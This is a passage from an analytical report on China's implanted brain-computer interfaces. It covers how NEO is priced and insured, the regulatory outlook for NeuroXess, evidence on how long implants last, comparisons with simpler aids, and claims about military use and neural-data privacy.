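In 2025, before the first implant was approved, the NHSA issued national guidelines with three price categories for BCIs, covering implanting a device, removing it, and fitting a non-invasive one. Platt explains that Chinese hospitals charge for a type of procedure, not a named product, so experts can define a category while the products are still in trials. Provincial authorities then set the amounts. Paradromics puts the fee for the procedure at about $900.

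Surgeons had already implanted NEO in 2023, and many groups were testing other devices, when the NHSA did this. Platt and Paradromics write as if no device existed yet. The agency did act a year before NEO's approval, which is unusually early for a health insurer.

The fee covers the hospital's procedure but not the implant. Surgeons at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan performed the first operation under the new prices in December 2025. According to Paradromics, research grants paid for the entire operation.

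NEO received its medical insurance code on 15 March 2026, two days after its approval, according to GMT8 Press' *The world's first brain-computer interface innovative product has obtained medical insurance coding* (2026). The code places NEO on the NHSA's list of medical consumables. A hospital needs the code to bill an insurer for the implant, but the code does not require any insurer to pay. Huashan filed the device's price with the insurance system on 28 April.

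Neuracle needed all of these steps before it could sell anything, and the hospital also had to prepare. Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) describes how Huashan brought in the equipment, screened patients and assessed the first one before the operation in July. These preparations took four months, so getting the code quickly made little difference to when the first patient got the implant.

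### Who pays the 400,000 yuan

The whole system costs about 400,000 yuan, or just under $60,000, according to 张's (2026) Yangcheng Evening News report, *40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方*. This is within Paradromics' estimate of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for the procedure, so the estimate looks fair despite coming from a competitor. 张 adds that patients still pay more than 300,000 yuan after insurance and calls this a big reduction. The amount patients pay is still more than seven times China's average annual disposable income per person, which was about 41,000 yuan in 2024.

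Public insurance has begun to cover BCI service fees in some places. By June 2026 Zhejiang covered them under certain conditions, and Beijing had put them in class A, the most generous category, according to 金融界's *高层调研点题“脑机接口”，多地将相关医疗费用列入医保支付* (2026). If the fee for surgery is about $900, full coverage would save a patient less than 2 per cent of the device's price. Chen and colleagues write that the national scheme does not yet broadly reimburse approved BCI products. They suggest that the government negotiate prices or tie payment to how well the treatment works.

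Private insurance helps NEO's patients more, at least in Shanghai. 虎嗅网 reported in June that Hu Hui Bao (沪惠保), a low-cost commercial policy for the city's residents, had added cover of up to 150,000 yuan for BCI surgery materials that patients would otherwise buy themselves. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) also describes the cover as commercial. 张 attributes the cover to the city's public medical insurance, probably by mistake.

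A full payout from Hu Hui Bao would leave the patient paying about 250,000 yuan, less than Zhang's figure. A deductible, or a policy that pays only a percentage, could explain the difference. In July, Huxiu still considered the payout rules and the patient's share unclear. A Shanghai resident with the policy should therefore expect to pay between about 250,000 and a little over 300,000 yuan, and someone without it could face the full price.

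Yicai Global's *China's Invasive BCI Surgery Receives Insurance Coverage for First Time* (2026), an August article by Deng Yong, a professor of healthcare law, concerns accident insurance, although its headline suggests broader coverage. PICC, a large state-owned insurer, had agreed to cover accidents in invasive BCI surgery at one hospital in Zhejiang. Such a policy compensates a patient if something goes wrong but pays nothing towards a successful operation. Economic Daily's *保险助力脑机接口走向临床* (2026) describes other new insurance for clinical trials and surgical accidents. Deng argues that insurers can't offer a standard product until they have common risk categories and enough data on claims. With so few patients, that data will take years to collect.

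News about insurance has misled some families. 凤凰网's *脑机接口进医保，医院门诊挤满了想试一试的人* (2026) describes a woman who took her brother's medical file to the BCI clinic at Xuanwu Hospital after seeing news that BCIs had "entered" medical insurance. He had had epilepsy for more than 20 years. The doctor told her that the hospital had no suitable study for him. Most of these clinics screen people for research and don't offer treatment. The one at Beijing Tiantan Hospital had seen more than 1,600 patients by the end of 2025, and about 10 per cent of those assessed qualified for a study.

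Neuracle had reported eight commercial implantations of NEO by late September 2026, so at most eight people could have paid for the implant. The company has not published how they paid. It had sold 13 systems, which would bring in about 5 million yuan even if it kept the entire list price. In 2025 it lost 230 million yuan, and more than 90 per cent of its revenue came from products that need no surgery.

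When NEO won approval, Neuracle promised to try to reduce manufacturing costs so that patients could afford it, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026). DIGITIMES's *中國侵入式BCI率先商用 硬體控制能力與付費門檻成普及關鍵* (2026), published at the end of October, still lists cost to the patient among the main barriers to wider use, along with how well the hardware can control things.

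### Approval and payment in the United States

After FDA approval, Medicare's separate assessment takes about five years for a new kind of device that needs a national decision, according to an article by Paradromics. The same article also gives the wait as "a year or more". The shorter figure may cover only Medicare's formal decision, while the longer one may also include the years a company spends gathering evidence for it. Of 64 new technologies that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019, only 44 per cent got any Medicare coverage.

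The RAPID programme of April 2026 would have the FDA and Medicare work in parallel, with Medicare publishing a proposed coverage decision on the day the FDA authorised a qualifying breakthrough device. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5343, would give breakthrough devices four years of automatic Medicare coverage, but it had not become law when Paradromics wrote its article.

Platt calls RAPID a reactive fix, since it came a month after NEO's approval, and suggests that patients may get the fastest access to a covered device in China. So far, patients there have access to NEO but little insurance coverage for it. If RAPID works as planned, Medicare could be paying for an American implant within months of its approval, whereas Chinese public insurance does not yet pay for NEO. But no implanted BCI has been through RAPID, and Medicare could also refuse to cover one or limit coverage to a few hospitals.

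The FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's electrode sheet, which sits on the surface of the brain, in April 2025, but only for up to 30 days in the body. Surgeons can use it to map the brain during treatment, so its clearance does not show whether Medicare would pay for an implant that a paralysed person uses at home.

### What this means for NeuroXess

NEO's approval is good news for NeuroXess's timetable. The NMPA accepted evidence from a trial of 32 people, apparently with no control group, whose main result was measured three months after surgery. Approval came about ten months after that trial began. NeuroXess began its own trial in July 2026, so at the same pace it would have approval around May 2027, well before its 2028 target for wide use of the implant.

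The review itself may have been very quick. On 8 December 2025, Pandaily wrote that Neuracle would soon submit its application, and the approval came 95 days later, just over half the 180-day average for devices in special review. Pandaily's information may have been out of date, in which case the review took longer.

NeuroXess can also draw on direct experience of NEO. Mao, the hospital president who leads NeuroXess's trial, was also a lead investigator for NEO and knows which tests and outcomes satisfied the regulator. This overlap has a drawback for patients, because a separate team would be more likely to notice a problem that his had missed.

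The NMPA has reasons to ask NeuroXess for more evidence. Unlike NEO, the company's implant has a battery and a long internal wire. These parts may fail only after years of use, so an average follow-up of eight months would miss some of the most likely failures. Chen and colleagues report that the agency's evaluation centre requires long-term data on implants and that most Chinese studies of invasive devices don't have enough. Requiring one or two years of follow-up would be reasonable, but it would take up most of the time NeuroXess has allowed itself.

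The trial has a good chance of meeting a target like NEO's. If eight contacts outside the dura are enough to distinguish a grasp from rest, 64 contacts beneath it should be too, because there are more of them and they sit closer to the brain. Meeting it would get NeuroXess an approval without proving that its implant is better than NEO. The company's best argument is that its patients have also controlled cursors and wheelchairs, which could help people who cannot move their arms at all. But its current trial focuses on arm and hand function, so if approved, the implant would compete with NEO for many of the same patients.

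Payment will probably limit NeuroXess more than regulation will. The price categories apply to any implanted BCI, and the NHSA could give the company's device a code as quickly as it did NEO's, but the patient would still have to buy the implant. NeuroXess has not announced a price, but its device has more parts than NEO and needs a bigger operation, so it is unlikely to be cheaper at first. If the company ran its planned factory at full capacity and charged what NEO costs, patients and insurers would have to pay 4 billion yuan a year, more than the entire Chinese BCI market was worth in 2024.

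## Whether implants last and beat simpler aids

Anyone who pays 400,000 yuan for an implant needs it to work for years and do things a microphone or eye tracker cannot. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* reports that about 120 people in China had lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month by early December 2026. Only a handful could have had one for two years, so much of the evidence on how long implants last comes from other countries and animals.

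### How an implant wears out

The body treats every implant as a foreign object. *Overcoming failure* (Dalrymple, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when an electrode enters the brain. Insertion tears small blood vessels and kills some neurons. Immune cells gather and release chemicals that harm more neurons and can damage the electrode's metal and insulation. Within days to weeks, support cells surround the electrode with scar tissue. An electrode can pick out single neurons only within about 0.13 millimetres, so a thin layer of scar and dead cells can make it lose much of its signal. The brain also shifts a little with every breath and heartbeat, so a stiff electrode rubs against the soft tissue around it.

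A surface mesh avoids the damage of insertion and doesn't need live neurons right beside each contact. The type of signal it records may also last longer. Solarana, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal multimodal assessment of neurodegeneration and vascular remodeling*, put penetrating probes into mice at an FDA laboratory. The number of spikes peaked three to nine months after surgery and then fell. High gamma, the frequency band that surface decoders rely on, stayed fairly constant for six months, though it later weakened in some animals. This is only indirect evidence about surface meshes because the probes were inside the tissue. The team also followed only two of the implanted mice for more than a year.

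Scar tissue still forms over electrode sheets placed on the brain's surface. Dalrymple and colleagues note that in rats, tissue from the membranes around the brain grew over such arrays, which can leave the contacts further from the cells. *Chronic subdural electrocorticography in nonhuman primates by an implantable wireless device* describes a wireless implant that gave useful signals in monkeys for more than a year, although its signal strength and number of working channels declined. After removing the implant, the researchers found no fault in the electrodes or the silicone sheet, so tissue growth may have caused the decline.

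The rest of the hardware deteriorates regardless of where the electrodes are placed. Moisture gets past seals, insulation cracks, and rechargeable batteries lose capacity. Dalrymple and colleagues list the area above the collarbone among the places where repeated bending can break a wire, and NeuroXess's wire has to pass near there to reach the chest. For deep brain stimulators, which have a similar layout, they report rates of 1.4 per cent for broken wires, 12.3 per cent for wires that move and 4 per cent for hardware infections.

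Their review also weakens Tao's argument for a battery that surgeons can replace through the chest, because infection is more likely when surgeons replace a stimulator's power unit than when they first implant it. Reopening the chest is still better than reopening the skull, but a 28-year-old may need many new batteries in his lifetime.

Signals drift even when every part works. A surface mesh may reduce the drift but doesn't remove it. Retraining the decoder usually helps, as long as enough signal remains to learn from.

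### Where "many fail within a year" comes from

Staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wrote in one passage that many implants tend to fail after the first year, but in another that many fail within the first year. Axios repeated the second claim, applying it to brain implants in general. None of the three sources the staff cite establishes either claim for the devices now in trials.

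One is the mouse study by Solarana and colleagues, which mentions earlier macaque research in which more than half the arrays failed within a year. That is almost certainly the survey of 78 silicon arrays in 27 monkeys described in *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*. Those arrays typically failed for mechanical reasons, such as a faulty connector. A fully implanted device has no connector through the skin, but its other joints can break.

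Dalrymple and colleagues report in a review that penetrating electrodes have lasted years to decades in people. They give a range of months to years for surface electrodes, but doctors usually implant those for short-term monitoring, so the shorter range is weak evidence of when they wear out. *Material and design strategies for chronically-implantable neural probes* (2025) covers probes that record single neurons deep in the brain.

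The claim is therefore mainly about penetrating electrodes, and the figure behind it comes from monkeys. The staff partly blame short battery life, but battery life cannot explain failures in wired arrays powered from outside the body. *Mechanical and Biological Interactions of Implants with the Brain* describes two early human cases that fit the claim. One person's array stopped after six and a half months because of a short circuit, and another's abruptly lost its signal after ten months.

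### The long-term record in people

BrainGate, the American research consortium, has the most thorough published safety record for penetrating arrays. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* covers 14 people who joined between 2004 and 2021 and had their implants for a median of 774 days (range 296 to 1,994). Tu reports 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. In the first year, according to Massachusetts General Hospital, no participant had a complication that required removing the implant, and the two deaths were from ALS.

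These figures measure how long implants stayed in the body, which can be much longer than they worked. The array that short-circuited at six and a half months was from BrainGate's first trial, and even the shortest implantation in the safety record lasted almost ten months.

Penetrating arrays vary widely in how long they keep recording usable signals. *Mechanical characterization of vertically aligned carbon nanotube forest microelectrodes for neural interfacing* cites an analysis of 55 arrays of the type BrainGate uses, in animals and people. Only 16 kept at least 40 per cent of their electrodes working for more than 800 days. Three lasted over five years, two of them in people. In one of the better cases, researchers in Pittsburgh used recordings made up to nine years after one man's surgery, in *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces*.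 Card and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of the electrodes in each of Casey Harrell's arrays could still detect spikes after 19 months.

*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2024) describes a Dutch woman with ALS who used a surface implant at home for seven years, the longest record for this type of implant. Like NeuroXess's device, hers had electrodes under the dura and a battery-powered unit in the chest. Her case is therefore the best precedent for the company's design. It also casts doubt on the claim, reported by Xu, that NeuroXess's device was only the second in the world with an internal battery.

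*Stability of a chronic implanted brain computer interface*, which appears to cover her first three years, reports that electrical resistance at the contacts rose until the fifth month and then levelled off. The high-frequency signal weakened slowly, but she kept control. She began to use the implant less after six years and stopped when she could no longer control it reliably. ALS destroys the cells that produce the signal, so the disease, rather than the hardware, may have ended her use. She needed only a simple click, and a slow loss of signal that leaves a click intact could still disrupt cursor control.

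Other results from surface electrodes cover shorter periods. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, 124 of a participant's 128 contacts were still usable after a year. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, probably about the same person, reports no device-related harm after more than two years.

### What Beinao-1's 170,000 hours measure

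In October 2026 the developers of Beinao-1, the implant that rests on the dura, reported more than 44 implantations, the longest in place for over 20 months, and 170,000 hours of safe operation, according to China Economic Net. By late November the total was nearly 200,000 hours, according to People's Daily Online's *「北脳1号」、人体への埋め込み手術40例以上を実施 麻痺患者の運動機能再建を支援* (2026).

The total of 170,000 hours by the end of October probably doesn't measure use. In June the total was 65,000, with nearly 30 people implanted, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Even if all 44 people had had the device since then, each would have had to use it about 18 hours a day to add the other 105,000. The developers are more likely counting every hour the implant is in the body.

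On that reading, 170,000 hours is about 7,100 days, or an average of five months per person. BrainGate's 14 participants had a total of 12,203 days, or about 293,000 hours. Rare early complications would be easier to detect in Beinao-1's larger group, and slow failures would be easier to detect over BrainGate's longer follow-up.

The person who has had the implant longest is probably the man Cheng describes, who received Beinao-1 in February 2025 after a spinal cord injury. He has since used it to control a robotic arm, a cursor and a muscle stimulator, and has regained some movement in his arms. The developers do not seem to have published how many of the device's 128 channels still work in him or anyone else.

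NeuroXess has released less data. There is little public evidence of how its first patient's implant has held up over 13 months, apart from the June chess game, which he probably played. The company has not published the implant's signal strength over time, his hours of use, or how often the decoder needs retraining.

### Luo's test for a person who can speak

Luo Minmin wants proof that an implant can do what voice commands and eye trackers cannot. An implant's advantage over these aids depends heavily on whether the patient can speak.

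| Aid | Speed | Preparation | Cost | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice control | About 150 words a minute | Little | Included with most phones and computers | No |
| Eye tracker | 30 selections a minute on large targets, 6 on small ones | Under 30 seconds, repeated if the user or screen moves | A few hundred dollars to over $10,000 | No |
| Harrell's implant, as a cursor | 20 selections a minute on large targets, 23 on small ones | About 9 minutes of calibration a day | Not on sale | Yes |
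| Harrell's implant, for speech | 56 words a minute | About 20 minutes, with a carer | Not on sale | Yes |

The selection rates for the eye tracker and the cursor are Card and colleagues' scores for Harrell, converted with the strict formula. His large targets were about 4.5 centimetres wide and his small ones about 2 centimetres.

Most people with a broken neck can still talk, so they can write much faster by dictating than by using a cursor. At his tested speed, the NeuroXess patient would write only about 6 to 12 words a minute if he picked one letter at a time.

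Voice control is much worse at steering a pointer or playing a game, and it is awkward in a noisy room or when the message is private. An eye tracker can help in some of these cases if the buttons are large. An implant should do better on small targets, and it leaves the user free to talk and look around while moving something. But nobody seems to have published a test comparing an implant with voice control in the same person.

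Harrell used his eyes to press the on-screen buttons of the BCI software and usually kept the brain-controlled cursor for his own computer.

For hand function, it is fairer to compare implants with devices that move the hand without brain surgery. *He Lost His Sense of Touch in a Spinal Cord Injury* (Marsa, 2026) describes NeuStim, a wearable that infers an intended movement from body language and stimulates the muscles. The FDA has cleared it as a muscle stimulator, and the first systems for clinics will cost about $25,000, less than half the price of NEO. Chad Bouton, chief executive of the company that makes it, also leads research on implants, so he has a stake in both approaches. Patients would learn more from a trial of NEO or NeuroXess's implant against a device like this than from another comparison with Neuralink.

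The risk of surgery is hard to quantify. For surface electrodes, Dalrymple and colleagues report infection rates of 2.4 to 15.6 per cent when the sheet lies under the dura, and rates of 1 to 7.3 per cent for blood collecting near the brain. Most of those patients probably had wires through the skin for epilepsy monitoring, so a sealed implant should carry less risk of infection. Someone who can already dictate messages and answer the phone would still need a substantial benefit to accept the surgery.

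### Luo's test for a person who cannot

For speech, Harrell's implant clearly lasted and beat simpler aids. It was about eight times faster than his older aids, and he used it on 364 of 397 days once his carers could start the system without a researcher. This steady use is better evidence of its value than a demonstration, because he could have gone back to the older aids at any time. He found silent speech less tiring, but the team did not measure fatigue systematically.

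The Dutch woman's implant was slow, but she used it more as ALS took away her control of an eye tracker. A person who loses both speech and reliable eye movement may have no way to communicate without an implant.

Current Chinese results are mixed. StairMed's patient got over 95 per cent of characters correct, and her implant would probably beat simpler aids if her results hold up at home. Beinao-1 has let people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, produce nearly 100 common words, according to Xinhua. That is a useful start, but some of them may be able to communicate as many words with a picture board. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) lists such boards among the existing aids, along with programs that read typed text aloud, and notes that these aids can be slow or require some movement.

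### What people with spinal injuries want back

Surveys partly support Luo's view that patients want more than a computer mouse. In *Gaps in recovery priorities*, a 2026 survey, people with spinal injuries gave more weight to bladder, bowel and sexual function than health professionals did, and less to arm and hand function. But the patient group included people with paraplegia, who can already use their hands.

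In *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences*, a survey of people of Chinese ethnicity, respondents paralysed in all four limbs gave arm and hand function a median rank of 2, ahead of trunk strength (3), bladder and bowel function (3) and walking (4). The differences among the top three were not statistically significant. Respondents with paraplegia put bladder and bowel function first and walking second.

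NEO and NeuroXess's first registration trial therefore aim at something their patients want. Luo is right about bladder and bowel function, but this survey gives less support to his emphasis on walking for people with high injuries. It can't settle the question of the mouse because its ranked choices didn't include using a computer.

### The reply from users and developers

Developers answer Luo by pointing to patients' independence. In late 2025, two patients in their 30s with high-level paralysis were controlling a wheelchair, sending a robotic dog to fetch deliveries and drinking with a robotic arm, according to China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids paralyzed patients* (2025). StairMed told Liu and Zhang that several of its patients had jobs again (*China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*, 2026). These are company and laboratory accounts of selected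 patients, though a job is a far more useful outcome than a high score on a grid task.

Users value gains that look small to other people. Keith Thomas, the American who can feed himself again, told Marsa that for a quadriplegic "even 10 percent... is a big deal" and that the surgery and years of rehabilitation had been worth it. He still needs round-the-clock care. His case also supports Luo's demand for comparisons, because he regained the strength to lift his hands to his face through physical therapy and a stimulation patch on the back of his neck, not through the electrodes in his brain.

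NEO's first commercial patient, Xu, can now pick up objects and pour water. He told Yicai Global that he wanted lighter equipment and more precise finger movements, so improving the glove might help him more than improving the electrode.

### When a trial ends or a company fails

Patients can lose a working device for commercial rather than medical reasons. In about 2013 an Australian woman with epilepsy had to give up an implant that warned her of seizures because its maker, NeuroVista, had run out of money. Second Sight, an American company, stopped making its retinal implants in 2019, leaving more than 350 users without reliable repairs or upgrades.

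A BCI user depends at least as much on the device's maker. The NeuroXess patient needs a working charger, updates to XessOS, someone to retrain his decoder, and eventually a new battery that fits NeuroXess's device. If the company closed, a hospital could remove the implant but could not easily keep it running.

Scar tissue can make an implant difficult to remove by binding it to the tissue around it. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* warns that nobody knows whether replacing a worn-out penetrating array is safe and effective. That article is about teenagers, but the problem is similar for a man in his twenties.

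China's research rules do not settle how implants will be maintained long term, and NeuroXess has not said publicly who would pay for its patients' care after the trial. The company could set aside money for repairs and removals and keep a stock of spare parts. It could also deposit its software and designs with Huashan so that another company could take over. State investors might help the patients of a failing company, but they have not publicly promised to do so.

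### What the registration trials should report

Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, reviewed trials of implants and found no standard set of outcomes that matter to patients. Without one, each company can choose the measure on which its device looks best.

NeuroXess and the developers of Beinao-1 should report results for everyone they implanted, including people who stopped using the device. At three months, one year and two years, they should give each person's number of working channels, signal strength and minutes spent retraining the decoder. They should report hours of home use separately from the time the device has been implanted. They should also list every infection, broken wire and repeat operation, whether or not doctors blame the device.

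The trials also need a comparison with simpler aids. Each participant could do the same tasks with the implant and with the best combination of voice control, eye tracking and switches that a therapist can set up. Trials of hand function should also include the push-button glove group that NEO's trial seems to have lacked. At 12 months, 81.3 per cent of NEO's participants had improved without the device's help, which is encouraging but leaves the same doubt about the effect of practice.

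Hours of paid care would be a useful measure of independence. If participants still use the implant on most days after two years, need less help, and can do things they couldn't with simpler aids, the benefit would be hard to dispute. Beinao-1 may provide the first large set of results, since its developers plan to apply for approval in early 2027, though only its earliest patients will have had the implant for two years by then.

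## Brain data, military use and privacy rules

Some American officials think a country with many patients could use brain recordings from their implants to train better decoders, and perhaps better AI of other kinds. They also expect armies to want the technology. The evidence for both ideas is much weaker than the evidence that implants can help paralysed people.

### Do more patients make better decoders?

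According to the data argument, a country that gives more people implants collects more recordings, which companies use to train decoders. The next patients then need less practice and make fewer errors, so the device attracts more patients, who supply more recordings. If every step holds, an early lead in patients would grow by itself, and a rival with better electrodes might never catch up.

So far, only about 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month, and their devices record different signals. StairMed's picks up spikes, while NeuroXess's and NEO's do not, so recordings from those two cannot be used to train a decoder that counts spikes.

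Brains also differ, even among people with the same implant. Surgeons place the electrodes slightly differently each time, and one patient may imagine closing a hand where another imagines pushing a mouse. The company also has to know what each person was trying to do at each moment, which is easy in a test but hard during everyday use at home.

Pooling recordings from other patients helps most when a patient's own decoder is slow to train. Casey Harrell, who has penetrating electrodes, could use a small vocabulary accurately after half an hour, so pooled recordings could not have saved him much time at that stage. Qian and colleagues' decoder, which used a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface, still made many mistakes after nine hours. NeuroXess may therefore gain more from pooling than rivals that use penetrating electrodes, but it has few patients' recordings to pool.

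A better decoder would do little at present to increase the number of patients. Few people have bought NEO so far, probably more because of its price than its decoder. Axios reports that finding trial participants is difficult because they must be profoundly disabled but healthy enough for brain surgery.

The loop is more plausible for wearable devices, because a company can sell thousands of headsets that don't require surgery. But scalp recordings lack much of the detail that an implant's decoder uses, so a lead in headsets would not automatically carry over to implants.

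Beinao-1's developers have more than 44 patients on one design, so they could test the argument now. They could train a decoder on recordings from ten people, then twenty, then forty, and measure how many minutes of calibration a new patient needs each time. If calibration time kept falling, the data advantage would be real. The developers do not seem to have published such a test.

### Training AI and flying drones

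Staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology write that BCIs could help train the next generation of AI models, not just decoders, and that treating brain data as a strategic resource could bring "enormous advantages" for AI development. They cite no experiment to support these claims, and their sources for the second are about privacy law.

The limits above apply if the staff mean decoders. If they mean general AI models, the amount of data looks tiny. NeuroXess records about 18,000 hours a year at its test site. If users conveyed 5.2 bits every second of that time, the first patient's reported rate, their choices would total about 42 megabytes, equivalent to the plain text of 70 novels. Chatbot developers train on trillions of words. The raw brain signals are far larger, and neuroscientists may learn a good deal from them, but I know of no reason to expect them to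 make a chatbot more capable.

On military use, the staff write that countries could control swarms of drones "at the speed of thought". They cite a 2019 MIT Technology Review article about the American military and a 2025 Red Cross blog post about whether BCIs can comply with the laws of war. Neither is mainly about a Chinese programme.

Starting in 2016, DARPA, the American military's research agency, put $65 million into six teams to build a two-way neural interface, Platt reports. Based on a model of how technologies spread, the academic paper *Neurotechnology and international security* predicts that China will nevertheless adopt BCIs before the United States, in both commercial and military settings. The paper also raises the concern that a late adopter would lose its say over the ethical and legal norms for using BCIs in war.

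### What Georgetown found in Chinese research

*Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of non-medical work. William Hannas and most of the team work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The team searched for BCI papers from 2020 to 2022 with Chinese authors to find out whether Chinese scientists were trying to enhance healthy people's minds.

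The search produced 1,562 papers. Two experts independently checked each for a current or potential use beyond restoring lost function, and both found one in only 106, or about 7 per cent. The team then followed co-authors and references from the relevant papers to find more, and finished with 663 papers and 114 patents.

"Potential use" is a loose standard. The final set includes work on electrode materials and signal processing, which could equally help paralysed patients. The 663 papers therefore show a substantial research base, but 663 is not the number of enhancement projects.

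Most of the papers used scalp EEG, and surprisingly many tried to detect emotions. About 84 per cent listed no foreign institution. Hannas and colleagues conclude that Chinese efforts are comparable in sophistication to American and British ones, and that they put China in a position to merge human and machine intelligence.

The study's two experts are more cautious about what scalp devices can do. Jennifer Wang compares reading the brain from outside the skull to listening to a concert through walls. Max Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist, writes that healthy people's use of headsets to control drones can be considered "gimmicks at this point", because hand controls carry far more information. But he thinks the signal is already good enough to reveal attention, fatigue or mood. He also judged it highly likely that Chinese research would soon lead to minimally invasive implants with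 much higher data rates.

Like a headset, an implant would have to outperform a joystick to be useful to a soldier with working hands, and by enough to justify brain surgery. The speeds reported for NeuroXess and Neuralink come from people who cannot use a joystick.

### Helmets at work and implants in hospital

Head-worn monitoring is the best-documented non-medical use in China. Workers in tunnelling, mining and power-grid construction wear safety helmets with EEG sensors, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The helmets track fatigue and attention, and warn managers when a worker seems to be getting less alert. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, has described similar caps on factory floors and trains, whose results go to employers and in some cases to the state. Chinese schools tried headbands that measured pupils' concentration, but stopped after a media backlash.

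Nobody gets NeuroXess's implant as a condition of a job, but an employer can require workers to wear these helmets, and the workers may gain nothing from the recording.

NeuroXess has ambitions outside medicine. Hannas and colleagues report that Tao aims to augment cognition and merge humans with AI, and that he predicts the "digitization of humans". So far the company has only talked about these goals, and both of its registration trials are aimed at restoring lost functions.

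Evidence of military work is harder to judge, because Hannas and colleagues deliberately left military applications out of their study. Their data still show that scientists at China's National University of Defense Technology were first authors on 24 of the papers, and that a military hospital supported Nankai University's work on electrodes in blood vessels. Platt adds that the Pentagon has described Chinese military research on using brain interfaces to improve soldiers' thinking.

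*Cognitive Warfare*, a report by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, takes the threat very seriously but found no public information that China is fielding working military BCIs. Secrecy could explain that. The public record shows research and stated aims, but no working weapon and no link between NeuroXess's patients and the army.

### The "brain-control" blacklist

Writers cite American sanctions more often than any other official act as proof of a Chinese weapons programme. Platt writes that the Biden administration sanctioned four Chinese companies in 2023 over alleged brain-control research, and presents this as a response to remarks Farahany made on a podcast that year.

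The official notice gives a different date and different targets. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes. The rule took effect on 17 December 2021, so a podcast from 2023 cannot have prompted it. Some reports give 16 December because the Commerce Department announced the rule that Thursday and published it on Friday, as Fox Business' *Commerce Dept blacklists 37 entities over ties to China, Iran military modernization* explains.

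The figure of four companies may come from the same document, which also lists two groups of four Chinese firms. It lists those firms for supporting military modernisation in general, without mentioning the brain.

The notice accuses the academy of using biotechnology for military purposes, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". It gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether this means weapons that a brain controls or weapons that act on a brain. The word "purported" also leaves open whether they work or even exist. According to CCAS, an Indian digest of press reports, an unnamed senior US official at the time listed brain-machine interfaces among the military applications China was trying to develop.

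Under the listing, anyone who wants to send the academy goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. NeuroXess is not in the notice. The United States has no general export control on BCIs. The Commerce Department raised the idea in 2018 but had not issued a final rule by August 2026.

### Does China lack rules on brain data?

The commission's staff write that China has no privacy or security regulations specific to neural data "to slow them down". The claim that China has no such regulations is close to correct. Zhu, Zhao and Li, in *Paradigm Shift in Global Governance of Medical Brain-Computer Interface*, also find no specific Chinese legal provisions on neural data, but add that the United States and the European Union have no BCI-specific laws either.

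Privacy law can slow Chinese companies down, contrary to the staff's suggestion that nothing does. Zhu and colleagues argue that brain recordings would probably count as sensitive personal information under China's Personal Information Protection Law. A company would then need a specific purpose, a real necessity and strict safeguards. It would have to explain why it needs the data and how its use could affect the person, and get separate consent. If it later changed the purpose, for instance from treating a patient to training a commercial model, it would have to get consent again.

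On paper, this is stricter than common practice elsewhere. Platt writes that patients today typically sign once, at implantation, for treatment, research and AI training together.

China's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), from the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, treat neural data as private. An ethics committee should approve what researchers collect and who can see it, and participants may withdraw at any stage. The guidelines allow some research on enhancing healthy people but define enhancement devices as non-invasive, so they do not provide for the augmentation by implant that Tao has talked about.

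These guidelines are not binding, and Zhu and colleagues find them too broad to be of much practical help. Newer documents go further. *Consent in flux*, an article on consent to BCIs, lists Chinese ethics guidelines from 2025 with detailed requirements for protecting neural data, and others from 2026 on reviewing BCI clinical research. The seven-agency industrial plan also tells officials to prevent "brain privacy leakage". *Ethical imperatives in the commercialization of brain-computer interfaces* finds that China's ethics rules do not fully cover commercial use or data sharing.

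The staff's choice of sources is odd. One is Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025), a law firm advisory that discusses US state bills. The other appears to be *Neural personal information and its legal protection*, an article about protecting such data under Chinese law.

Enforcement against state bodies is a better reason for concern. China's privacy law lets them handle personal data without consent when their legal duties require it, so a rule that restrains NeuroXess may not restrain the police or the army. A patient would also have little chance of challenging them.

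### American and European rules

The United States has no federal law on neural data. The main proposal is the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025. It would give the Federal Trade Commission a year and $10 million to study the subject, including exports, foreign investment in BCI companies and the upkeep of implants after trials end.

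The bill's only direct limits would apply to federal agencies. After the study, officials would have 180 days to write guidance and 60 more to make it binding. The ban on violating the guidance would take effect a year later, about two years and eight months after the bill became law. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, and it lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

States have moved faster. Pluribus News counted five with neural-data laws by July 2026: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware has since become the sixth, with a law that requires opt-in consent from January 2027, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

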